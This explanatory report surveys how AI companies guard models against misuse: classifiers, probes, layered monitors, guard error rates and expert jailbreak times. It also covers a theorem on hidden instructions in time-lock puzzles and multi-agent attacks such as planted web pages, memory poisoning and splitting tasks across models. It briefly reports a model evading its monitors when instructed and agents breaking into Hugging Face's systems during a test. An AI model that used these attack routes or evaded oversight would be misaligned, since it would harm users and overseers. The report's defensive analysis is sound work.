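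In June 2026 Anthropic took one of its models off the market because of a dispute over classifiers. It had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with strong cyber safeguards, alongside Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later the US government placed both under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality at once, so it suspended access for everyone. In a statement that day, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) on his blog, the company said the government's letter gave no specific reason.

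Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that people who defend software do this work routinely.

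Anthropic's explanation depends on what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still yields nothing dangerous. Anthropic had made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it says the Amazon bypass fell within that margin.

The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks new techniques. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

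Anthropic has since begun to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that reveals only what weaker models can already do would score low on the first criterion.

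### Google's probes for Gemini

Google uses probes to detect cyber misuse of its Gemini models. Harmful requests in this area closely resemble the daily work of programmers and security staff. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that informed the probes now in use.

They found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Many probes average their scores over the whole prompt, which dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 50 are harmful and score 5 while the rest score −1. The average is −0.97, so the probe treats the prompt as harmless. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe that uses the highest-scoring token instead:

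score = Σ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ), summed over the probe's heads h

Each head is a separate list of learned weights vₕ, and yⱼ is a processed version of the activations at token j. In the example, a probe with one head would score the prompt at 5. Another version takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which makes it less sensitive to a single odd token. Training ordinary probes on long prompts instead would have raised training costs more than tenfold.

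Google's cascade relies more on its probe than Anthropic's does. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is very low and flags it if the score is very high. Only the uncertain cases go to a language model. One such cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

These figures come from Google itself and cover prompts, not replies. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The probes can find ordinary misuse with little compute, but Google still needs other safeguards against people who try to evade them.

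### OpenAI's layered monitors

OpenAI has used a two-stage monitor since 2025, at first for biology. Its first stage screens for topic, whereas Anthropic's screens for signs of harm or a jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the current version, which covers biological and chemical dangers and cyberattacks.

A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns one of these subjects. If so, a second model reasons about where the reply falls in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. This second model resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, the open guard that reads an operator's written policy. If a student asks how viruses enter cells, the first stage should send the conversation on because it is about biology, and the second should let the answer through. Many harmless conversations reach the second stage, but an attacker can avoid that stage only by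 hiding the subject of the conversation.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations. If they detect that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the reply while another check runs, then blocks the reply or lets it continue. OpenAI first used this arrangement with GPT-5.6 Sol and must train the classifiers separately for each model.

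OpenAI also monitors Astra for harm that no user asked for. The monitor checks the model's written reasoning, its actions and the conversation for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, for example by deleting data without permission. It can pause or end a conversation, but it runs alongside the model, so a harmful action may happen before it intervenes. For some requests through OpenAI's programming interfaces it can only send an alert, and one interface has no such monitoring. The system card also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instruct it to. A monitor that relies on this reasoning could become less dependable as models improve.

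Safeguards also have to be running wherever a model could cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face during an internal test. Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

### Accounts and trusted users

Companies also monitor accounts, partly to catch harmful projects that users split across several conversations. When an account sets off OpenAI's monitors often enough, automated systems, and sometimes people, review it more closely. OpenAI may then monitor the account more heavily, make the model refuse more often, remove access to advanced biology or cyber abilities, or ban the user. A business that serves many people through one account can attach an identifier to each person's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off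 the rest. A determined attacker may still divide the work among several accounts, which OpenAI lists among the threats it plans for.

Trusted access relaxes some restrictions for people whose identity or employer the company has checked. OpenAI runs one programme for biology research and another, called Daybreak, for people who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with ordinary access completed 2.4% of tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92%, but it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests that were not limited to defensive work.

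The 2.4% figure also indicates how much legitimate work the ordinary safeguards block. Trusted access lets defenders do some of that work, but it also makes their accounts more valuable to steal. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

### What outside bodies have checked

Most of the success and refusal rates for these systems come from the companies, even where outsiders carried out the attacks. HackerOne's participants attacked Anthropic's classifiers, but Anthropic chose the questions, ran the grading and published the results. Cunningham and colleagues also thank the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and FAR.AI for attacking versions of the newer system, but don't give separate results for each. CAISI later tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June update. Anthropic says CAISI agreed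 that both versions were extremely strong, but gives no figures from those tests.

OpenAI reports that four private firms looked for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Unlike ordinary users, the firms could see which layer had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own automated search, which also had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits. OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place.

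SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. On this test, OpenAI's stricter safeguards stopped more harmful requests but raised false refusals from 1% to 4.7%. The 4.7% rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because SecureBio's questions are about biology, while most of Claude's traffic has nothing to do with weapons.

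## How often do guards err, and how do they fare against determined attackers?

Researchers outside the AI companies can seldom test private classifiers such as Anthropic's, so most independent comparisons cover guards that anyone can download. These comparisons use ordinary text to measure how often a guard flags harmless material and how often it misses harmful material. A guard that does well on ordinary text can still fail on prompts designed to get past it.

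### False alarms and missed harm

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards from 2024 with six general-purpose models on the same English texts, about 200 from each of seven public test sets. Roughly half the texts were harmful. Hu instructed the general-purpose models to decide whether to flag each text and to state how confident they were. The table gives error rates in per cent, including those of two small OpenAI models that Hu added for reference.

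| Model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3 | 10.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1 | 26.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7 | 24.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly everything and had an accuracy of 54%, while OLMo-2-7B missed more than half of the harmful texts and had an accuracy of 68%. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a guard's errors are mostly false alarms or missed harmful texts.

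All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the six general-purpose models did on average. That average, 32.9%, was easy to beat because Llama-3.1-8B alone accounts for much of it. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm. Hu left one of the seven test sets out of the guards' results because it concerns everyday morality, so these figures are not exactly comparable with those in the table. Even so, an operator could probably have done better with GPT-5.4 mini and a plain instruction than with Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma.

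A guard can also err mostly by flagging harmless texts in one test and mostly by missing harmful ones in another. Among the 18 guards in *TRACE*, the ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 flagged harmless texts far more often than they missed harmful ones. Hu found the opposite for ShieldGemma. The two tests use different texts and different definitions of harm, and either could explain the disagreement. PolyGuard-8B had the most balanced errors on *TRACE*'s prompts, flagging 9.1% of harmless prompts and missing 9.6% of harmful ones.

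Developers of newer guards report lower error rates. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-Guard, which wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set it was not trained on. On WildJailbreak, which includes prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, it flagged 9.05% of harmless prompts and missed 3.3% of harmful ones. Nobody else has yet repeated these tests.

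Making a single guard's adjustable threshold stricter blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Across different models, however, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between false refusals and compliance with harmful requests. It tested 21 language models, none of them guards, and a sample that small could hide a moderate correlation. False refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%, and Airavata, the model with the highest rate, still complied with 11.7% of harmful requests. Many of the false refusals concerned persuasion or political disagreement, which suggests that the models were reacting to sensitive subjects rather than to signs of harm.

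### Confidence and human review

Many operators send doubtful cases to a person, which works only if the guard's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. A well-calibrated guard is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Hu sorted decisions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. The guards had an average gap of 13 percentage points on test sets that did not overlap with their training data. The general-purpose models had a gap of 20.5 points, and all six were overconfident.

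An operator can correct much of this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by a constant T:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the model's original probability that the text is harmful. The operator fits T to labelled examples. Hu's values of T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, so an original probability of 99% becomes about 85% for OLMo and 62% for Llama. The correction reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. However, it doesn't change any decisions, because a probability above 50% stays above 50%, and it keeps the texts in the same order of confidence.

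That order determines how much human review helps. When Hu set aside the half of the texts on which each model was least confident, the error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but was still 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. The two models were about equally well calibrated, and the best of the six, but OLMo was often as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers. An operator who plans to use human reviewers should therefore check how well a model's confidence separates errors from correct decisions.

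### When harmful requests are rare

Test sets such as Hu's are about half harmful, while real traffic is mostly harmless. This makes a large difference to what a flag means. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of those that the guard catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the guard catches 95% of those. In a million requests, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones. If it also flags 0.38% of harmless requests, that adds about 3,800 false flags, so only about 2% of its flags are right. With a false-flag rate of 0.05%, there are about 500 false flags, and about 16% of its flags are right. The rate would have to be about 0.01% for half the flags to be right.

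These rates are illustrative. The 0.38% and 0.05% match refusal rates that Anthropic has published for two generations of its classifiers, but the 0.05% includes correct refusals, and the true share of harmful requests is unknown. The arithmetic still shows why a flag is weak evidence against a user. If every harmless request were equally likely to be flagged, a user who sent 100 of them would have a 32% chance of at least one false flag at the 0.38% rate and a 5% chance at the 0.05% rate. In practice, false flags fall mostly on people such as biologists and security staff, whose ordinary work resembles misuse.

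A second check makes flags much more reliable. If it kept 95% of the correct flags in the example and cleared 99% of the false ones, about 90 correct and 38 false flags would remain, so 70% of the remaining flags would be correct. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use two-stage systems for this reason. The gain is smaller if both stages tend to make the same mistakes.

Whether a guard is worth having also depends on how serious each error is. Hu expresses the average cost per request as

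cost = (1 − π) · f + π · λ · m

where m is the share of harmful requests missed and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. When 5% of texts are harmful and both errors matter equally, OLMo-2-7B costs 0.12 per text and Qwen2.5-32B costs 0.18, so Hu's analysis favours OLMo when harm is rare. But flagging nothing at all would cost only 0.05. If a miss is ten times worse than a false alarm, Qwen costs 0.22, OLMo 0.36 and flagging nothing 0.5.

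In the example with 1 harmful request in 10,000, the guard with a false-flag rate of 0.38% is better than no guard only if a miss is at least 40 times worse than a false alarm. An operator could easily consider a miss that much worse when the request is for help with a biological weapon, but perhaps not when it is for a rude joke. So it makes sense that companies reserve their strictest classifiers for a few severe dangers.

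### Old attacks and unfamiliar prompts

Testing a guard against a fixed list of known attacks is common, but it usually overstates the guard's robustness. Developers may have trained the guard on the same attacks, deliberately or because the list is public, so it may recognise the wording without recognising the harm. Real attackers can also change a prompt that fails. Even a guard that blocks nearly every attempt is likely to miss one eventually, and an attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer attempts to get through.

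*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guards and found a gap of 57.2 percentage points between performance on public benchmarks and on new prompts. The gap probably came from learning patterns specific to the benchmarks or from training on the benchmark prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B did best on known attacks, but a different guard did best on another measure. Two guards, Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, sometimes wrote harmful content instead of labelling a prompt. A guard built from a language model can evidently inherit that model's weaknesses.

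Guards can also be less accurate in languages other than English, as Llama Guard 4 was in Meta's own tests. It flagged fewer harmful replies in those languages but also fewer harmless ones, so part of the difference may come from an effectively more lenient threshold. Hu's comparison is entirely in English, so it can't show whether other guards have the same weakness.

Disguised prompts lower guards' scores further. Under one class of attack in *TRACE*, YuFeng-XGuard-8B and PolyGuard-8B had F1 scores of only 35 and 30 out of 100 for judging a model's final replies, though both are among the better guards on *TRACE*'s other tests. The attacks did not need to be tailored to either guard.

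Defences do even worse against adaptive attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used such attacks to defeat 12 published defences, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them.

### How long experts need to break a safeguard

If attackers can eventually beat every defence, measuring how much work they need is more useful than measuring whether they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the experts had found one in every system they had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model with no safeguards.

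The effort needed to get past safeguards had risen sharply for some systems. The Institute tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading models released six months apart. It took 10 minutes to succeed with the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness. The later model required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

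Two models are not enough to establish a trend, and protection varied widely among recent models. In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the Institute said the experts needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content (Davies, 2025). He also reported that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Companies put most of their effort into a few subjects, and a classifier trained to detect biological weapons does little to stop fraud.

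More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into its safeguards. It found less progress in safeguarding open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a user can easily undo the refusal training and switch off any separate guard.

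In the most recent results, from spring 2026, the Institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from verifying the final version.

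According to the security site Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card, the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks, but the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI had itself used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to search for universal jailbreaks. Several hours of expert work could still defeat the cyber safeguards of a leading model in 2026. The results don't show that safeguards have weakened since the seven-hour test, because that test was about biology.

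The same company's safeguards did better in FAR.AI's July 2026 search for universal jailbreaks, which combined publicly documented techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of more than $14,200. The two results are compatible because the Institute's experts could invent new techniques and had worked on versions from before the launch.

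Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a technique can replace much of an expert's time with computing power, so a safeguard that takes a person seven hours to break could take an attacker much less of their own time.

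### Why no fast filter can catch everything

Tests have not yet settled whether better engineering could produce a guard that nobody can beat. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no guard can be unbeatable if it checks only prompts and runs much faster than the model it protects.

Their main proof depends on time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle is a message that its sender can lock quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computation. The standard design, from 1996, requires the solver to calculate

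x^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes that only the sender knows. The solver has to square a number t times, and each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers are little help. The sender can use the primes to take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that there is no such shortcut without the primes, but nobody has proved it.

The argument then has four steps.

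1. Take any source of innocent prompts that varies its wording enough for the choices to carry a hidden message.
2. Imagine a second source that makes those choices according to a time-lock puzzle containing a harmful instruction. Its prompts look just as innocent.
3. Imagine a language model that recovers the puzzle from the wording, spends the time needed to open it, and follows the instruction.
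4. A filter that is much faster than this model cannot open the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt. It has to accept both or reject both.

Ball and colleagues also proved versions in which the filter can run for far longer than the model, as long as it runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for feasible computation. These versions need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but the model has to cooperate with the attacker, using either a secret key they share or a public key of its own.

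The theorem shows that such models can exist, but not that Claude, Gemini or GPT is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, and developers do not normally build chatbots to look for puzzles in a user's choice of words. The result matters most to someone who buys a model from a developer they do not trust, because a filter around the model could not rule out hidden behaviour of this kind.

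A simpler version of the problem already occurs without cryptography. The UK AI Security Institute points out that an attacker and a capable model may communicate in a language or encoding that a weaker guard doesn't understand. A developer can reduce this problem, though not the time-lock problem, by training the guard on more languages and encodings.

The theorem about prompts also doesn't rule out output guards, which may recognise the harmful text a model writes after a hidden instruction gets past an input guard. Ball and colleagues accept that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem about outputs covers harm that is hard to recognise, such as a long business plan that quietly disadvantages certain customers. Under the same assumption about time-lock puzzles, they prove that some harmful outputs can't be distinguished from safe ones by any efficient filter,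 even one that runs for longer than the model. But they define harm in a special way that suits the construction, so the result has little bearing on plain instructions for making a weapon, which are what companies' classifiers mainly look for.

Filters that rewrite prompts, such as SemanticSmooth, have a related limit. Ball and colleagues show that if a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text) can survive a given kind of edit, a hidden instruction can too. No one has yet built a watermark that provably survives every edit that preserves meaning, so it is unclear how far this limit applies to paraphrasing.

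Two kinds of guard fall outside the theorem about prompts. The first is linear probes, which read a model's activations, while the theorem assumes a filter with no access to them. The second is a guard as large as the model, which could also solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with such a guard could use it in place of the model, and would still have to make the guard itself safe. Their first objection is less convincing when the guard has only a narrow task. Anthropic's prototype used classifiers as large as the model they protected, and its main drawbacks were cost and false refusals.

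Ball and colleagues prove that no guarantee for external filters can hold for every model, but a filter could still work well on a particular one. Their conclusion that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement is therefore broader than what they prove.

### The value of a guard that attackers can beat

Guards that an expert can defeat still stop most people, since many who would misuse a chatbot have neither the skill nor the patience for hours of attempts. FAR.AI's cost estimates and the Institute's 40-fold difference suggest that good safeguards make known methods much less useful.

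Even a temporary delay can be valuable. The Institute expects dangerous abilities to become gradually cheaper to reproduce in models without safeguards. Strong protection on the leading models gives governments and others time to prepare, which the Institute calls an "adaptation buffer". For example, software companies could use a new model to find and repair security flaws before criminals have an equally capable one.

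Failed attempts also make an attacker easier to detect. If a guard flagged half of an attacker's attempts, ten attempts would produce about five flags, while ten harmless requests would produce an average of 0.04 at a false-flag rate of 0.38%. Account reviews triggered by repeated flags, such as OpenAI's, use this difference, but an attacker can still spread the work over several accounts or harmless-looking requests.

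A guard can reduce misuse of the model it protects without reducing overall misuse by the same amount. An attacker whom one company stops can switch to another company's model, as FAR.AI notes, or run an open-weight model at home and leave no trail.

The guard may also add less protection than its detection rate suggests, a problem that *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) states in its title. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and a guard also catches 90. If their errors were independent, one request would get past both. If the guard caught exactly the requests that the model refused, ten would get through, as many as without the guard. An operator should therefore measure the guard on harmful requests that the model answers.

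### What each kind of test can establish

Claims about guards often go further than the test behind them. The table sets out what each kind can reasonably support.

| Test | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled benchmark | One guard makes fewer errors than another on these texts, under these rules | The same error rates will occur in an operator's own traffic |
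| Sample of real traffic | The guard blocks a given share of requests | The guard catches nearly all harm, since nobody knows how much it missed |
| Fixed list of attacks | The guard stops people who copy those attacks | The guard resists new attacks |
| Adaptive attack | A success proves that the guard can be beaten | A failure proves that it cannot |
| Timed expert attack | A skilled person can beat the guard within the recorded time | Every attacker will need that long |
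| Impossibility theorem | No filter of a stated kind works for every model | A particular filter fails on a particular model |

The number of failed attacks is also informative if the researcher says how they chose the attacks. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques from a list on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. If the attempts were independent, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations would work. This estimate doesn't cover attacks that use techniques missing from the list.

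## Why might a defence for one model fail in a group of agents?

Nearly all the evidence on guards and smoothing comes from settings with one model and one conversation. Defences built for such settings rely on the assumptions that harm is visible in a single message, that untrusted text arrives only in the user's prompt, and that the danger lies in what the model writes. They also rely on the assumptions that nothing carries over after the conversation and that different checks rarely fail on the same input. Interaction between agents can make each of these assumptions false, even if every agent is guarded as well as a chatbot would be.

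In the office system for booking staff trips, a planner directs a researcher and an executor. Suppose each agent has its own guard, which receives only that agent's inputs and outputs.

### Harm that no single message contains

A guard that labels messages one at a time can find harm only if some message is harmful by itself. For example, a dishonest employee who wants to know whose homes will be empty could ask the office system for everyone's travel dates and, a few days later, for their home addresses so that taxis can collect them. Both requests are normal for a staff trip, so neither gives grounds for blocking it, but the two replies together show which homes will be empty and when.

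Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe this limit formally. They define a filter as a function that receives one string and returns it if it belongs to a permitted set, or otherwise returns a permitted string such as a refusal. The filter can guarantee that every string it releases is permitted, but not that people will use those strings harmlessly, because it may never receive the plan for combining them or the other pieces that the plan needs. They note the same loophole in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where several robots each take an apparently innocent step and together poison a person.

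An attacker who splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces has to know how the pieces fit together. A chatbot that will write any letter of the alphabet doesn't help anyone spell out a secret they don't know. In a multi-agent system, however, the planner supplies this knowledge. It divides each job into parts, gives each agent only its own part, and combines the results. A guard on the planner can still stop a plainly harmful request, but it may miss one that a user spreads over several days.

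Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring what an attacker learns from a whole set of replies. If the attacker gives the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of p before the exchange and p′ afterwards, the leakage is

p′ · ln(p′ / p)

A rise in the attacker's confidence from 10% to 90% counts as about 2, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as about 0.02, because the attacker is still very unsure. The researchers tested biology and chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3 flags when someone asks them directly. On the biology questions, one attacking model gained 0.95 by asking only related, innocent-looking questions, compared with 0.43 when it used the jailbreak program PAIR. The innocent-looking questions also triggered 0.34 Llama Guard flags per attack, compared with 1.15 for PAIR.

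Preventing this kind of leakage makes a model less useful. If each reply leaks at most ε on average and the replies don't depend on one another, k replies leak at most k·ε. To keep the total for 100 replies below 1, each can leak only 0.01. The defence that Glukhov and colleagues propose withholds replies at random to meet such a limit. If the most revealing reply would leak 0.5, the model can answer only 2% of the time, even when honest users ask about the same subject. This is a worst-case bound, and an operator could accept more leakage on most subjects.

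An attacker can also split the work between models with different weaknesses. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A leading model will do the difficult part but refuse the harmful one. A weak model with little safety training will attempt both but fail at the difficult part. An attacker can therefore complete the task without a jailbreak by giving the difficult part to the leading model and the harmful part to the weak one.

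Their largest effect came from a test that asked for working programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone never produced one and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded at most about 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Splitting the task without changing models barely helped, so the gain came from combining them. The gain was smaller with Mistral 7B, another weak model, which succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude. These models are old, and GPT-4, not security experts, judged the results. But the main point doesn't depend on the exact figures, because Claude's part of the work was harmless and even a perfect defence on Claude would have had nothing to block.

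### Untrusted text from a trusted colleague

An input guard that checks the user's prompt suits a chatbot, because most attacks on a chatbot arrive in that prompt. In the office system, the attacker's text is more likely to come from a hotel website. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer security researchers, lists web pages, documents and tool outputs among the channels an attacker may control. A language model processes text from all these channels in the same stream as its instructions, with no built-in separation between the two.

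Suppose a planted page gives a false account number for hotel deposits. The researcher includes the number in its report, and the planner tells the executor to pay that account. The planner and the executor each received the number from an agent in their own system, so it now looks like part of an internal instruction, although no agent has checked it.

PromptGuard 2 could scan the web page, but it looks for explicit attack techniques, and a false account number isn't one. If the page did contain a hidden command, the researcher's summary might keep the command's meaning but lose the wording that a guard would detect. In *When Safe Agents Fail Together* (September 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues describe this as a loss of provenance. Each exchange can be valid, while the record of where the information came from disappears in a summary or handover.

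### Actions instead of words

Most guards judge whether a text is harmful to read. An order to pay €400 into an account is harmless to read, but carrying it out may do harm, depending on who owns the account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore places the danger at the action boundary, where an agent opens files, runs commands, sends data or changes stored information. In one of its cases, a coding agent leaked secret keys through a routine network command that needed no human approval.

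Operators divide authority between agents to limit such damage. The researcher can't make payments, so if a planted page misleads it, the result should be no worse than a bad report. But the researcher influences the planner, and the planner instructs the executor, so the page can still affect a payment. The researcher's and executor's guards can both miss the attack, because the report looks ordinary and the executor is allowed to make the payment.

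Some guards for single agents check actions. AlignmentCheck, for example, compares an agent's actions with the user's request. But if it runs only on the executor, the request it receives is the planner's order to pay the false account, so the payment matches the request.

### Planted text that stays in memory

A chatbot without long-term memory starts each conversation afresh, so a failed attack leaves nothing behind, but agents often keep notes, plans and files for later use. If the researcher saves the false account number in the office's shared notes, the executor may use it for another trip months later. By then the hotel's page may be gone, and the new user's request is innocent. Blocking the page would not help, because the number is already in the notes.

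A single assistant with long-term memory has the same weakness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also describes a case in which attackers planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that exposed the user's later conversations. With several agents, the planted text can also spread. The planner may copy the number into a supplier list, and a newly created agent may inherit that list. Yang and colleagues stress that stopping further spread does not repair the system, because someone still has to find and correct every copy.

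An attacker who plants a note in stored text also gets repeated attempts without further effort, because agents may read the note many times. A guard whose verdicts vary may eventually let the note through, and a guard that always gives the same verdict will miss the note every time if it misses it once.

### Checks that make the same mistakes

Three guards between the website and the payment should be much safer than one. If each misses 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is

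0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

or one attack in 8,000. If the three guards are identical and read the same text, they miss the same attacks, and 5% get through. The two extra guards then add cost but no protection.

Even a small overlap in the three guards' errors removes most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose 1% of attacks exploit a weakness common to all three, and their remaining errors are independent. Each guard still misses 5% of attacks overall, but together they miss about 1%, which is 80 times what they would miss if all their errors were independent. An operator who installs the same guard product on every agent should expect considerable overlap.

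The same problem affects agents that check one another. The planner could ask three researchers to confirm the account number and accept the majority answer. If all three run on the same model and read the same website, their agreement is little better evidence than a single report. Classical results on distributed computing guarantee agreement if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty, so a group of seven can tolerate two faulty members, but one planted page could mislead all seven.

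### Smoothing in a chain of agents

SmoothLLM has further problems inside a group, because agents exchange exact codes as well as ordinary sentences. A booking system might use a standard 36-character identifier for each reservation. SmoothLLM alters characters throughout a message, including any codes. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, the chance that the whole identifier survives is

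0.95³⁶ ≈ 16%

A model can usually understand a misspelt word, but it can't guess a missing character in a random code. The vote only separates harmful replies from harmless ones, so it doesn't prevent this problem, and the executor would be working from a damaged identifier about five times in six.

Replacing one unbroken run of characters does less damage. A 20-character patch in a 400-character message leaves the identifier intact about 86% of the time, but patches also gave the weakest protection in SmoothLLM's two-copy test. The variant that answers the original prompt after judging it harmless preserves the identifier along with any attack in the prompt. An operator could exempt recognised codes from the changes, but would need rules for account numbers, file names, web addresses and program code.

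Running ten copies of each prompt also means that a job needing 12 agent calls now needs 120. At the speeds Lin and colleagues measured for their own ten-copy defence, 12 calls in a row would take about a minute and a half instead of eight seconds. The operator also has to stop the copies from acting before the vote, or the office could pay the deposit ten times.

SmoothLLM's guarantee doesn't apply when one agent rewrites another's text. Robey and colleagues' k-unstable assumption is based on the number of characters that differ between a suffix and an altered copy of the same length. If the researcher agent summarises a page that contains the suffix, the planner receives a new text of a different length, and the count no longer applies. The summary may destroy the attack, or it may turn gibberish into a readable instruction, as paraphrasing sometimes did in tests of SemanticSmooth. The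 guarantee covers neither case, and neither does Kumarappan and Mehrotra's more cautious version, which also counts changed characters.

Smoothing can carry a guarantee between agents when they exchange numbers. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing*, studied agents that each hold a number between 0 and 1 and try to agree on a common value. Before an agent accepts a neighbour's number, it queries the neighbour several times with slightly different inputs, discards the most extreme answers and averages the rest. It smooths its own decision in the same way. Their theorem, adapted from the one for images, says that an agent's most likely decision stays the same if false reports shift its inputs by less than

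(σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

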